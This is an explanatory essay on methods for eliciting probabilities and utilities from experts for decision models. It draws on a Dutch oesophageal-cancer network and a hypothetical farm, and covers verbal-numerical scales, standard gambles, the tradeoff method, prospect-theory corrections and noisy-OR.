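The doctors began with a plain scale and marked all the answers for one situation on the same line. For a certain type of large tumour, they made four marks, one each for the chance that the patient could swallow solid food, puréed food, liquids or nothing. The doctors said the scale gave them "very little to go by", and they tended to space their marks evenly. The questions were in mathematical notation, and the doctors kept confusing the two sides of the vertical bar in expressions like Pr(liquid food | large tumour).

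Frequency questions failed because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the doctors could not picture 100 patients with the same combination of features. They found the lotteries far-fetched and sometimes unethical, as in Renooij's example of winning a holiday if a patient dies. The team worked on these attempts on and off for more than a year. Van der Gaag and colleagues accept that more training would have prevented some of the problems, since the doctors had little experience expressing their knowledge as probabilities. But even with training, the slower methods would have taken too long for thousands of numbers.

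The team then replaced the notation with short texts about a single patient. One text described a patient with a polypoid (stalk-like) tumour less than 5 cm long and asked how likely it was that the tumour had reached the muscle layer of the oesophagus wall but gone no deeper. The doctors no longer had to imagine a crowd of patients, and the descriptions often reminded them of real ones. Each text had a vertical line beside it, with numbers on one side and words on the other. The facilitators grouped questions whose answers had to sum to 100% on the same sheet or consecutive sheets, so the doctors could spread them out on a table. They advised the doctors to answer the easiest question in each group first, then divide the remaining percentage among the others.

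### Placing the words on the scale

Words alone would have been too vague. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the public's average interpretation of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and of "common" from 34% to 71%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, with or without words, led to better agreement with a standard scheme of meanings than words alone did.

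In *Talking probabilities*, Renooij and Witteman (1999) describe four studies they used to choose and place the Dutch words. They first asked 53 people, mostly students, to list the expressions they used for probability. The participants listed 144, but only seven came from 15 or more people. Renooij and Witteman added "undecided" as a midpoint and asked 95 other students to rank the eight words. The order was fairly stable when the words stood alone, but when they appeared in sentences about medicine, 20 of 43 students seemed to rank the sentences by how true they were instead.

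In the third study, 84 students compared the words in pairs and marked on a 10 cm line how much their meanings differed. Renooij and Witteman used these distances to calculate the best-fitting position for each word, with "impossible" fixed at 0% and "certain" at 100%.

| Word | Calculated position | Position on the final scale |
|---|---|---|
| certain | 100% | 100% |
| probable | 86% | 85% |
| expected | 79% | 75% |
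| fifty-fifty | (added later) | 50% |
| uncertain | 25% | 25% |
| improbable | 16% | 15% |
| impossible | 0% | 0% |

They dropped "possible", which got the same value as "probable", and replaced "undecided", which came out at 38%, with "fifty-fifty". They also made small adjustments by judgement, because comparing opposites such as "certain" and "uncertain" had pushed words towards the ends of the scale. On the printed scale, the words are near the numbers but not directly beside them, so that nobody reads the words as exact translations.

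The fourth study tested whether the words and numbers had the same effect on decisions. For example, 123 participants decided whether to prescribe a drug when an allergy was "improbable", or when its probability was 15%. *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale* (Witteman and Renooij, 2002) reports that the choice of words or numbers did not affect the decisions.

### Speed and effort

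The two doctors discussed each question and marked an agreed answer. Van der Gaag and colleagues give the doctors' rate as 150 to 175 probabilities an hour. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013), an earlier conference paper from 1999 that later went online, gives it as 150 to 200. At that rate, 1,000 probabilities take between five and seven hours, whereas the full SRI protocol would take 500 hours at thirty minutes each. The farm's 66 probabilities would take less than half an hour instead of 33 hours.

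Those rates leave out some of the work. This part of the network had 900 probabilities by the team's final count, and the interviews took about ten hours, an average of 90 probabilities an hour. The quoted rate presumably excludes explanations and other discussion. For each of the five interviews, the facilitators also spent about 10 hours preparing and 2 to 5 hours processing the answers. For 1,000 probabilities, that is about 11 hours of interviews and 67 to 83 hours of preparation and processing. The method therefore saves far more of the experts' time than of the facilitators', which is usually the right priority.

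The doctors did not have to judge all 900 probabilities separately. The definitions of the cancer stages settled 144 of them, and the team calculated another 241 from what it called trends. For example, the doctors remarked that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than those with polypoid tumours of the same length. The team took this to mean that, at each depth of invasion except the deepest, 10% of patients would move one level deeper. Suppose the probabilities of the four depths for a polypoid tumour are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. For an ulcerating tumour they become:

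- 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36
- 0.30 − 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.31
- 0.20 − 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.21
- 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12

The new probabilities still sum to one. The team could compare 23 of the trends with patient records. The records supported 9 of these, though there were often too few patients for a firm conclusion.

### How good the answers were

The doctors found the new method much easier than the earlier ones, but they took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, not 15% as the students had. Oncologists rarely say "impossible", especially to patients, and use "improbable" for things that almost never happen. Because the line also had numbers, the doctors could put their mark lower. On a scale with words alone, the team might have recorded a probability three times too high.

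The doctors may have favoured the printed numbers. Excluding zeros and ones, 20% of the probabilities they gave directly matched a printed number exactly. Van der Gaag and colleagues suspect a bias, while Witteman and Renooij stress that the other 80% fell elsewhere. Some bias seems likely, because the printed values 15% and 85% were among the ten most common direct answers, and there is no other obvious reason to prefer them to 10% and 90%.

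The team also tested the network on patients. It entered each patient's symptoms and test results, and compared the most probable of six cancer stages with the stage on record. The two matched for 94 of 155 patients (61%) in the 1999 test and 80 of 156 (51%) in a later one. The team then found several faults in the records. The doctors now thought the recorded stage was wrong for 10 patients, and many records included a finding that the cancer had spread but not the test that had shown it. After the team corrected the data and added three variables for missing tests, the stages matched for 132 of the 156 patients (85%). The team had checked every record, including those where the network was already right. But it made the changes after seeing the errors and retested the network on the same patients, so the figure might well have been lower for new patients.

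The individual probabilities were less accurate. The records held enough data to estimate 368 of them, and the doctors' answers fell within the 95% confidence interval for 250 (68%). If the doctors had been exactly right about these patients, that figure should have been close to 95%. The intervals were also wide, at 0.25 on average, so even a rough answer could fall inside one. Evidently the network could find the right stage for most patients even though many of its probabilities were imprecise. The team had always meant the answers as a first draft, to be refined where a sensitivity analysis showed that precision mattered.

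Witteman and Renooij later tested the scale on 107 students, using eight questions with known answers, such as the chance that two people in a class of twenty share a birthday (41%). Students who saw both words and numbers were no more accurate than those who saw numbers alone, but they were more certain of their answers and found the questions easier. Greater certainty is no advantage without greater accuracy, but ease matters when an expert has to answer hundreds of questions. When 21 other students answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, the correlation between their first and second answers was 0.75.

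Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, compared three scales with 86 Dutch general practitioners: words only, numbers only, and both. For twelve simple cases, the type of scale made no significant difference to the answers. The least experienced doctors tended to prefer words, and the most experienced tended to prefer numbers. When a case had several possible diagnoses, the probabilities added up to more than 100% on every scale, with an average total of about 182% in one case with six options. The combined scale therefore seems to make the work more comfortable without making the answers more accurate, and the facilitator still has to check that the probabilities sum to 100%.

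### Accepting any statement the expert will make

More than a quarter of the probabilities came from the doctors' remarks about trends, which did not answer any question on the sheets. In *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, a 1995 paper later put online, Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013) had already proposed a method that can use almost any such remark. The expert can give a number, a range, an ordering, or only the direction in which one variable affects another. Each statement becomes a constraint on the joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of the variables' states.

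Reduce the farm to two variables: pests (many or few) and yield (high or not). The joint distribution has four unknown probabilities, which sum to one:

- a: many pests and a high yield
- b: many pests and no high yield
- c: few pests and a high yield
- d: few pests and no high yield

Suppose the agronomist makes three statements:

- Many pests occur in 10% of seasons: a + b = 0.1.
- The yield is high in 40% to 60% of seasons: 0.4 ≤ a + c ≤ 0.6.
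- A high yield is at least as likely with few pests as with many: c / 0.9 ≥ a / 0.1.

Together these statements imply that the chance of a high yield with few pests is between 0.40 and 0.67, although the agronomist never estimated it. With many pests, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.60. This range is wider because seasons with many pests are rare and have little effect on the overall figure.

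To find a single estimate within such a range, Druzdzel and van der Gaag have a computer generate joint distributions at random and keep those that satisfy every constraint. The probability's average over these distributions can then serve as the estimate. In an example about HIV infection with four yes-or-no variables, they collected 10,000 distributions that fitted statements such as "needle sharing causes 10% to 25% of infections". One of the probabilities they needed could still be anything from 0 to 1, but the sample provided an average for it. That average depends on the analysts' assumption, which the expert did not state, that all the distributions that fit are equally likely.

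If no distribution satisfies all the statements, they contradict each other, and the facilitator can ask the expert which one to change. The main obstacle is computing time, because four yes-or-no variables have 16 combinations, but 40 have more than a trillion. Druzdzel and van der Gaag therefore divide the network into small groups that keep each variable together with its parents. They built only a slow prototype for illustration and did not report a trial with experts.

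### Which formats could serve for utilities

A short text can describe an outcome as easily as it can describe a patient. The farmer could read about a season with medium income, a 45-hour working week and unchanged soil, and mark on a line how good it would be. A frequency question would make no sense here, because no number of seasons in 100 expresses how good an outcome is. A probability wheel cannot measure a utility by itself, but it can display the chances in a gamble. Bets can be used unchanged, because they began as a way to measure utilities. Renooij traces them to the standard gamble of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

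A utility scale would need different anchors, because "terrible" and "excellent" do not mark particular outcomes the way "impossible" and "certain" fix the ends of a probability scale for everyone. The ends of the farmer's scale should be the worst and best of the 27 outcomes, described in enough detail for the farmer to imagine them. The anchors in between should be outcomes the farmer knows, such as the wet year when half the crop rotted, or last year's good harvest with its 70-hour weeks. Witteman and Renooij suggest replacing the words on their scale with ones familiar in the expert's field, but anchors for utilities have to be familiar to the individual respondent.

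A group of students also can't decide where those anchors go on the farmer's scale. Averaging many people's judgements made sense for "probable" because speakers of a language roughly share the word's meaning. The position of the wet year on the farmer's scale is itself a utility, so the facilitator has to elicit it from the farmer before using it as an anchor.

Putting related questions on one sheet would still help the farmer compare outcomes, but utilities have no fixed total to check the answers against. Orderings and ranges can constrain utilities too. If the farmer prefers medium income with light work to high income with heavy work, and the soil is the same in both cases, the first outcome must have the higher utility.

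People may still give different answers on a scale than in a gamble. In the health studies that Renooij cites, people's utilities were significantly lower with a scale than with standard gambles.

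## Asking for a single utility

If the farmer marks a season at 60 on a line from 0 to 100, the facilitator cannot simply enter 0.6 in the influence diagram. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that even someone who follows expected utility perfectly might mark the line using another increasing function of utility, such as its square root. The marks would rank the outcomes correctly, but averaging them could give the wrong gamble the higher score, so facilitators ask about gambles directly.

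*Utility Assessment Methods* (Farquhar, 1982) reviews about two dozen ways of asking such questions. The two most common are the standard gamble and the certainty equivalent. In the examples below, workload and soil health stay fixed and only the farm's income varies, from $20,000 (utility 0) to $100,000 (utility 1).

### The standard gamble

A standard gamble finds the chance of the best outcome, against the worst, that is as good as a given outcome for certain. To find the utility of $50,000, the facilitator can proceed as follows:

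1. Offer the farmer a choice between $50,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $100,000 with probability p and $20,000 otherwise.
2. Start with a high p, such as 0.95, at which the farmer takes the gamble.
3. Switch to a low p, such as 0.40, at which the farmer takes the $50,000.
4. Alternate between high and low values, closing the gap, until the farmer finds the two options equally good. Suppose this happens at 0.70.

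Options that are equally good have the same expected utility, so

u($50,000) = 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70.

The answer is the utility, with no further calculation. The outcome does not have to be a number. The facilitator could replace the $50,000 with "medium income, light work and unchanged soil" and the two payouts with the best and worst of the farm's 27 outcomes, then ask the same question.

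### The certainty equivalent

For a certainty equivalent, the facilitator fixes the gamble and varies the sure income. Suppose the gamble is an even chance of $100,000 or $20,000, and the farmer finds it exactly as good as $38,000 for certain. Then

u($38,000) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The gamble pays $60,000 on average, so this farmer would give up $22,000 of average income to avoid the risk. Decision theorists call such a person risk-averse. Someone who would give up the gamble only for more than $60,000 is risk-seeking.

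The facilitator can now use $38,000 as a payout in two further gambles:

- An even chance of $20,000 or $38,000 is as good as $28,000, so u($28,000) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- An even chance of $38,000 or $100,000 is as good as $54,000, so u($54,000) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

By these answers, the first $8,000 above the minimum is worth as much to the farmer as the last $46,000 below the maximum. The facilitator can draw a rough curve from the answers to the three questions and use it to estimate the utility of other incomes. This method works for income because the farmer can name any amount, but not for soil health, because none of its three levels is likely to match the gamble exactly.

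In theory, the two questions must agree. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, write both as one equation,

u(S) = p · u(G) + (1 − p) · u(L),

where S is the sure amount, G the better payout and L the worse one. The facilitator fixes three of the four quantities and asks for the other. Leaving p blank gives a standard gamble and leaving S blank gives a certainty equivalent. (Analysts can also leave G or L blank, but seldom do.) If the farmer finds $38,000 as good as an even chance of $100,000 or $20,000, then a standard gamble for $38,000 should produce the answer 0.5.

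### Five choices that change the answer

Hershey and colleagues identify five choices an analyst must make when writing gamble questions. Under expected utility theory, none of these choices should affect the result, but Hershey and colleagues conclude that all five do. A later version of the work, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1988), defines a bias as a violation of the theory's axioms, its basic rules about preferences.

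The choice of which quantity to leave blank has had the most study. Hershey and colleagues went back to a review by Fishburn and Kochenberger of 30 published utility curves for changes in wealth or returns on investment. The reviewers had split each curve at a target and classified the shape on each side, which they could do for 28 of the curves. Hershey and colleagues sorted these by the question that had produced them:

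| Question | Curves | Risk-seeking below target | Risk-averse above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| Standard gamble | 11 | 2 | 3 |

Answers to the two questions suggested almost opposite attitudes to risk. However, the curves came from only five studies, with different people and different problems, so the choice of question may not explain the whole difference. Hershey and colleagues propose that certainty equivalents generally make people look more risk-seeking. The table fits this rule below the target, but above it the standard gamble produced more risk-seeking curves.

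*Bias in Utility Assessments* reports later experiments in which the size and direction of the bias depended on the probability in the gamble and the gap between its payouts. Giving people an explicit anchor could also change both the size and the direction. A facilitator therefore cannot correct for the type of question by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

The analyst also chooses the probabilities and payouts. The levels used bias the answers systematically, although a curve built from even chances should match one built from 30% and 70% chances. The analyst must also decide whether to describe the payouts as gains, losses or a mixture. Hershey and colleagues find that a curve from −$1,000 to $1,000 differs depending on whether the analyst uses gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss, or studies gains and losses separately and joins the results. The two methods should give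 the same curve. On the farm, $50,000 could be described as "an income of $50,000" or "$10,000 less than last year", and the farmer may well react differently.

Answers also depend on whether people are taking on a risk or handing it over. The analyst can ask for the lowest price at which someone would sell a gamble they hold, or whether they would give up a sure gift to get the same gamble. Hershey and colleagues expect people to tend to prefer whichever one they have.

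The last choice is how to describe the gamble. Hershey and Schoemaker (1980), in *Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses*, found that people were more averse to risk when a choice was presented as insurance than when it was presented as a plain gamble. Wakker and Deneffe cite an experiment in which gambles on coloured chips in a box usually produced more risk aversion than simulations of real decisions. If the aim is to advise on spraying, questions about harvests and prices are probably a better guide than questions about lotteries, though these too can be worded in different ways.

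### Why the answers depart from the theory

One cause is that people weight probabilities unevenly. Wakker and Deneffe cite studies in which the average person treats probabilities below about one third as higher than they are, and those above it as lower. Hershey and Schoemaker saw the same pattern when people chose between losses.

Suppose the farmer treats a 0.7 chance as if it were 0.6. The farmer's answer to the standard gamble for $50,000 was 0.70, so the sure income is really as good as

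0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60.

The facilitator accepts the probability as stated and records a utility of 0.70, although the true utility is 0.60. This error changes the advice if a merchant now offers a contract that guarantees $50,000, while the open market gives a 65% chance of $100,000 and otherwise $20,000. The market's expected utility is 0.65, so the facilitator would recommend the contract even though the market is the better choice. The same error affects certainty equivalents. If the farmer treats an even chance as 0.42 and gives $38,000 as the certainty equivalent, the facilitator records a utility of 0.50 for that amount when the true utility is 0.42.

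It is fair to ask whether 0.60 is the true value, because the farmer, left alone, would probably sign the contract. Someone who treats 0.70 as 0.60 presumably treats 0.65 as less than 0.60. Wakker and Deneffe reply that expected utility is a standard for making good decisions, and that people's answers may fall short of it. On this view the farmer wants a 65% chance to count as 65% but misjudges it, as people misjudge distances in haze. A farmer who understood the figures and still wanted the extra caution would be rejecting the standard itself, and adjusting the utilities would not settle that disagreement.

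A related cause is the special appeal of certainty. Farquhar describes an experiment by Tversky in which many people preferred $45 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The same people preferred a 1 in 20 chance of $100 to a 1 in 10 chance of $45. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference means that

u($45) > 0.5 × u($100),

and the second that 0.05 × u($100) > 0.10 × u($45), or

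u($45) < 0.5 × u($100).

No utility function satisfies both. When the experimenters pointed this out, most participants were mildly embarrassed, but very few wanted to change their choices. Both common questions compare a sure outcome with a risky one, so both are subject to this effect.

Researchers disagree about whether the appeal of certainty is just an extreme case of uneven probability weighting. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011) found in *Uncertainty Equivalents* that expected utility described people's choices well when no option was close to certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of people. These results contradict the usual account of probability weighting, and Andreoni and Sprenger think a direct preference for certainty is the simplest explanation.

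People also judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. In a standard gamble, the sure $50,000 stays fixed while the probability changes, so the farmer may treat it as money they already have. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain $50,000 or lose $30,000, and the farmer demands a high probability of the gain. In a certainty-equivalent question, the sure sum keeps changing, so it is a less natural reference point.

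Uneven weighting of probabilities cannot by itself explain why the two questions disagree about the same gamble. A farmer who treats an even chance as 0.42, and so finds the gamble as good as $38,000, will treat an even chance the same way when the facilitator fixes $38,000 and asks for the probability, so the answer should still be 0.5. *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes a test based on this reasoning, in which people answered one question and later a linked version of the other, for gains and for losses. Under any model that averages utilities, even one with distorted probabilities, the two answers should agree. When they don't, a shifting reference point may be the reason. Attention may be another, since Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people who have to answer with a probability concentrate on the probabilities, and so on the risk.

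### The tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe designed a question in which distorted probabilities do not matter. The farmer compares two gambles, neither of them certain, that depend on the same event. The event here is a rise in the world wheat price, with probability p:

| | Price rises | Price does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Gamble B | X | $20,000 |

Gamble B is $10,000 worse if the price does not rise. The facilitator asks how large X must be to make up for that, and the farmer says $52,000. The facilitator then replaces the $40,000 in gamble A with $52,000, leaves the right-hand column unchanged, and asks again. This time the farmer says $66,000.

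Each answer means that two gambles have equal expected utility:

p · u(52,000) + (1 − p) · u(20,000) = p · u(40,000) + (1 − p) · u(30,000)

p · u(66,000) + (1 − p) · u(20,000) = p · u(52,000) + (1 − p) · u(30,000)

Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p × [u(52,000) − u(40,000)] = (1 − p) × [u(30,000) − u(20,000)]

p × [u(66,000) − u(52,000)] = (1 − p) × [u(30,000) − u(20,000)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. As long as p is not zero, it cancels:

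u(66,000) − u(52,000) = u(52,000) − u(40,000).

The step from $40,000 to $52,000 is therefore worth exactly as much to the farmer as the step from $52,000 to $66,000. If the farmer distorts the probabilities, some weight a takes the place of p and some weight b takes the place of 1 − p. The two equations become

a × [u(52,000) − u(40,000)] = b × [u(30,000) − u(20,000)]

a × [u(66,000) − u(52,000)] = b × [u(30,000) − u(20,000)],

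and a cancels just as p did. A different weight would have led the farmer to name different incomes, but the steps between them would still have been equal in utility.

Two more questions might give $82,000 and $101,000. Setting the lowest income in the sequence at 0 and the highest at 1, the utilities are:

| Income | Utility |
|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0 |
| $52,000 | 0.25 |
| $66,000 | 0.50 |
| $82,000 | 0.75 |
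| $101,000 | 1 |

The facilitator never needs to know p. The event can be one that the farmer thinks about anyway, and its chance can even be described by a word such as "probably", as long as the farmer gives it the same weight in every question. In some theories, the weight of an event depends on whether it brings the better or the worse payout, so to keep the weight constant, the two incomes in the right-hand column should both be below all the others, as they are here, or both above. For a similar reason, the incomes in the sequence should be all gains or all losses.

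### Testing the tradeoff method

Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on 54 students and medical residents in Copenhagen and Leiden. The participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and compared two operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. They learned only a rough figure for the chance of each disease. The sequence started at 6 years, and each participant then answered four tradeoff questions. Certainty-equivalent questions followed, and 20 of the participants also answered standard gambles for the lifespans that they had just named. These are the average answers of the people whose responses Wakker and Deneffe could use:

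| Utility by the tradeoff method | Tradeoff answer | Certainty equivalent | Standard gamble for the tradeoff answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 years | 10.1 years | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 years | 15.2 years | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 years | 21.4 years | 0.875 |

If people followed expected utility, the two columns of years would match, and the last column would contain 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The certainty equivalents were modestly lower, and the standard gamble gave the shortest of the three lifespans a utility more than twice the predicted 0.25.

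In a second experiment, 42 finance researchers and economics students compared investments that depended on an election. Their standard gamble answers averaged 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, closer to the prediction but still significantly above it. Their certainty equivalents did not differ significantly from their tradeoff answers. Under the two common methods, people appeared more risk-averse about years of life than about money. Under the tradeoff method, the two utility curves had nearly the same shape, so the extra caution about life seems to come from how people handle risk rather than how they value years.

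These results show that the methods disagree, but the main reason to trust the tradeoff answers is the algebra. All the outcomes were imaginary, and the participants always answered the tradeoff questions first, which may have affected their later answers. Wakker and Deneffe also left out 13 of the 54 people in the first experiment. Nine could not answer, left gaps or contradicted themselves, and for the other four no lifespan was long enough to balance the final question.

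### What the method costs

The tradeoff method needs one more question than the other methods to find the same number of utilities. The farmer's four answers determined three utilities between 0 and 1, for which three certainty equivalents would have been enough. The questions are also harder to understand at first because both options are gambles, although Wakker and Deneffe expect people to find them easier with practice.

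A more serious drawback is that an error in one answer carries into later ones. If the farmer carelessly says $55,000 instead of $52,000, every later question is based on the wrong amount. When each answer has a random error of the same typical size, the errors partly cancel, and the total error grows with the square root of the number of answers. The ninth value in a sequence is therefore about three times as uncertain as the first. Certainty equivalents have the same problem when one answer becomes a payout in the next gamble, as $38,000 did, but standard gambles between fixed extremes avoid it. The facilitator can check for such errors by repeating part of the sequence with a different pair of incomes in the right-hand column, which should lead to the same steps.

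In the two experiments, 16 of 81 participants took a short cut by adding the same amount each time, which makes the utility curve a straight line whatever they prefer. The certainty-equivalent questions did not prevent short cuts either, since 20 people answered them by calculating the average payout.

The facilitator also cannot decide in advance where the sequence will end. The outcomes must vary in small steps, which rules out a direct sequence for soil health. The facilitator may be able to get around this by measuring the utility of income first, then asking what income, with moderate work and unchanged soil, would be as good as a given outcome. If the farmer finds "medium income, heavy work and better soil" as good as $66,000 with moderate work and unchanged soil, the two have the same utility, provided the income sequence assumed that same workload and soil.

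### Correcting the answers by formula

Instead of changing the question, an analyst can adjust the answers. The adjustments usually come from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose, which combines uneven weighting with loss aversion. Suppose the farmer treats the sure $50,000 as the reference point, and let u be its utility. The gamble offers a gain of 1 − u and a loss of u. If losses count λ times as much as gains, the farmer finds the options equal when

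w(p) × (1 − u) = λ × v(1 − p) × u,

where w(p) is the weight the farmer gives to the chance of the gain and v(1 − p) the weight given to the chance of the loss. Solving for u gives

u = w(p) / [w(p) + λ × v(1 − p)].

With undistorted probabilities and λ = 1, this formula gives p, the ordinary answer. If losses count double (λ = 2), the farmer's answer of 0.70 becomes 0.70 / (0.70 + 2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.54. If the farmer also treats the 0.70 chance as 0.60 and the 0.30 chance as 0.35, the answer becomes 0.60 / (0.60 + 2 × 0.35) ≈ 0.46.

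Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, give corrections of this type for both common questions. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancies between standard gambles and certainty equivalents. This is encouraging because the corrections did not guarantee that the two sets of answers would agree. They recommend using the corrected figures only when the analyst cannot resolve the biases by talking with the respondent.

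This caution is sensible because weights estimated from other people may not fit the farmer, and the example shows how much the result can depend on them. If Andreoni and Sprenger are right that uneven weighting is the wrong explanation, a formula built on it could mislead even for an average person. A simpler remedy is to use gambles with a probability of one third, which people on average neither inflate nor shrink. As Wakker and Deneffe note, this removes the distortion for the average person but not for each individual.

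### Whether there is a utility to find

All these methods are meant to recover a number that the respondent already has. Slovic's review of constructed preferences casts doubt on this. Some of the evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated earlier laboratory experiments. Patrons chose between pairs of bets and also put a price on each bet. They often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, whether the bets were favourable or unfavourable. Random error in measuring a fixed preference would produce reversals in both directions, but the bet that patrons preferred depended systematically on the type of question.

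The facilitator may also help create the preference. Farquhar summarises research on how analysts can shape a person's answers, and perhaps even what the person values, by framing the problem, choosing the form of the response and controlling the respondent's point of view. Hershey and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to speak of "the utility function" for a given person.

Wakker and Deneffe describe the aim as constructing a utility that is rational and still represents the respondent, who resolves inconsistencies as they appear. A facilitator therefore does not need to uncover a hidden number. Some answers are at least repeatable. In an experiment reported in *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people judged air pollution policies by their cost to consumers and the illness and deaths that would remain. Their direct ratings of the outcomes were quite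 reliable and stable over two weeks.

Stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who uses the same short cut twice will give the same answer twice. Farquhar therefore recommends using more than one method. If a standard gamble gives a utility of 0.70 for $50,000 and another method gives 0.55, the farmer can say which seems closer, and why. The gap may not matter even if it remains. If the open market offered an 80% chance of $100,000 instead of a 65% chance, it would beat the $50,000 contract at any utility between 0.55 and 0.70, and the facilitator could stop asking. At 65%, the advice depends on the farmer's utility for $50,000, so more questions are worth the farmer's time.

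### How each kind of question depends on the other

Bets for eliciting probabilities rely on an assumption about utilities, namely that the prize is worth the same whatever happens. This is reasonable for an agronomist with no money in the harvest, but not for the farmer, who needs cash most after a bad year. Suppose the farmer believes that a high yield has a probability of 0.7, and that a prize would be worth 1.5 times as much without one. A ticket that pays on a high yield is then worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A ticket that pays when a wheel stops on red, which has probability p, could pay after either kind of harvest, and is worth

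p × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.5) = 1.15p.

The farmer values the tickets equally when p is about 0.61, so the facilitator records 0.61 as the chance of a high yield, even though the farmer believed it was 0.7.

Eliciting utilities with gamble questions requires the opposite assumption, that the respondent takes the stated probabilities at face value. The farmer who treated 0.7 as 0.6 did not meet this assumption. Errors about utilities can therefore lead to errors in the elicited probabilities, and vice versa.

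The tradeoff method removes one side of this dependence because it measures utilities without needing a known probability. Wakker and Deneffe point out that an analyst can then use those utilities to work out a person's probabilities from further choices. But this second step fails if the value of money depends on the event. The tradeoff method can measure how the farmer values income after a good harvest, and separately after a bad one, but it cannot put the two scales in a common unit. A farmer who pays a lot for a ticket that pays out after a bad harvest may think a bad harvest is likely, or may need the money more if one comes. An analyst cannot tell which from the farmer's choices between such bets.

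## Filling a large probability table from a few answers

Even if each answer is quick, an expert who fills in a complete table must give one for every free probability. The oesophageal cancer team avoided some of these questions by using the doctors' remarks about trends. Other methods avoid many more by having the expert answer a few questions about a table and using a formula to fill in the rest. Each formula relies on an assumption about how the parents combine, so the facilitator should explain that assumption and let the expert reject it.

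### Intermediate nodes and impossible combinations

One method is to change the graph so that no node has many parents. Bielza and colleagues do this with their 972-probability table for the cost of a course of treatment, in which five treatments with three options each lead to one of five cost levels. They replace this table with running totals. The first new node holds the cost of the first two treatments, the next adds the third treatment, and so on:

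- The first two treatments have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and each row needs 4 probabilities, which makes 36.
- Each of the three later tables has 5 × 3 = 15 rows, one for each earlier cost level and treatment option. At 4 probabilities a row, that makes 60.

The total is 36 + 3 × 60 = 216.

Many of the remaining entries are zero because a running total of costs cannot fall. If the total is already high, it can only stay high or become very high, so that row needs one probability instead of four. Rows starting from very low, low, medium, high and very high need 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 probabilities respectively, or 10 for each treatment option instead of 20. Each later table therefore needs 30, and the total drops to 36 + 3 × 30 = 126.

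The saving is possible only if the running total records everything about the earlier treatments that affects the final cost. If the first and fourth treatments can share one hospital stay, they cost less together than separately, but the running total does not show whether the patient is already in hospital. In their neonatal jaundice model, Bielza and colleagues combined these two techniques with simple rules for causes and effects, which cut the number of probabilities by 77% overall and by 98% for one table.

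Modellers call the use of intermediate nodes "parent divorcing". On the farm, soil and rainfall could feed into a new node called growing conditions (poor, fair or good). Yield would then have two parents, growing conditions and pests. The tables for growing conditions and yield each have 9 rows and 18 free probabilities, so the agronomist gives 36 instead of 54. If a fixed rule determines the growing conditions, such as "as good as the worse of soil and rainfall", the agronomist gives only the 18 for yield.

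The choice of parents to group matters because the new node hides the difference between them. If poor soil and low rainfall both lead to poor growing conditions, the network has to predict the same pest damage in both cases. In their review of ways to simplify a network's structure, Drury and colleagues therefore recommend grouping the parents that interact most with each other.

Removing a parent is simpler. Without the pests variable, the yield table would have 18 free probabilities, but the network would predict the same harvest whether or not aphids infested the field. Experts find it fairly easy to compare how much influence parents have, and Drury and colleagues advise removing only parents that have little influence.

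### Noisy-OR

Some effects have several causes, any one of which can be enough. Suppose aphids, frost and spray drift can each damage the leaves of the crop. A full table for leaf damage has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. With a noisy-OR model, the agronomist only gives the probability that each cause would damage the leaves by itself, say 0.8 for aphids, 0.5 for frost and 0.3 for drift. When several causes are present, the leaves escape only if every one of them fails to do damage, so

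P(damage) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where the product covers only the causes that are present. With all three,

P(damage) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.93.

With aphids and drift but no frost, the probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. Ten causes would need ten probabilities instead of 1,024. The basic formula gives a probability of zero when no listed cause is present, but modellers can add a "leak" for unlisted causes. If unlisted causes damage the leaves in 10% of seasons, the chance that the leaves escape damage when all the listed causes are present falls from 0.07 to 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.063, and the probability of damage rises to about 0.94.

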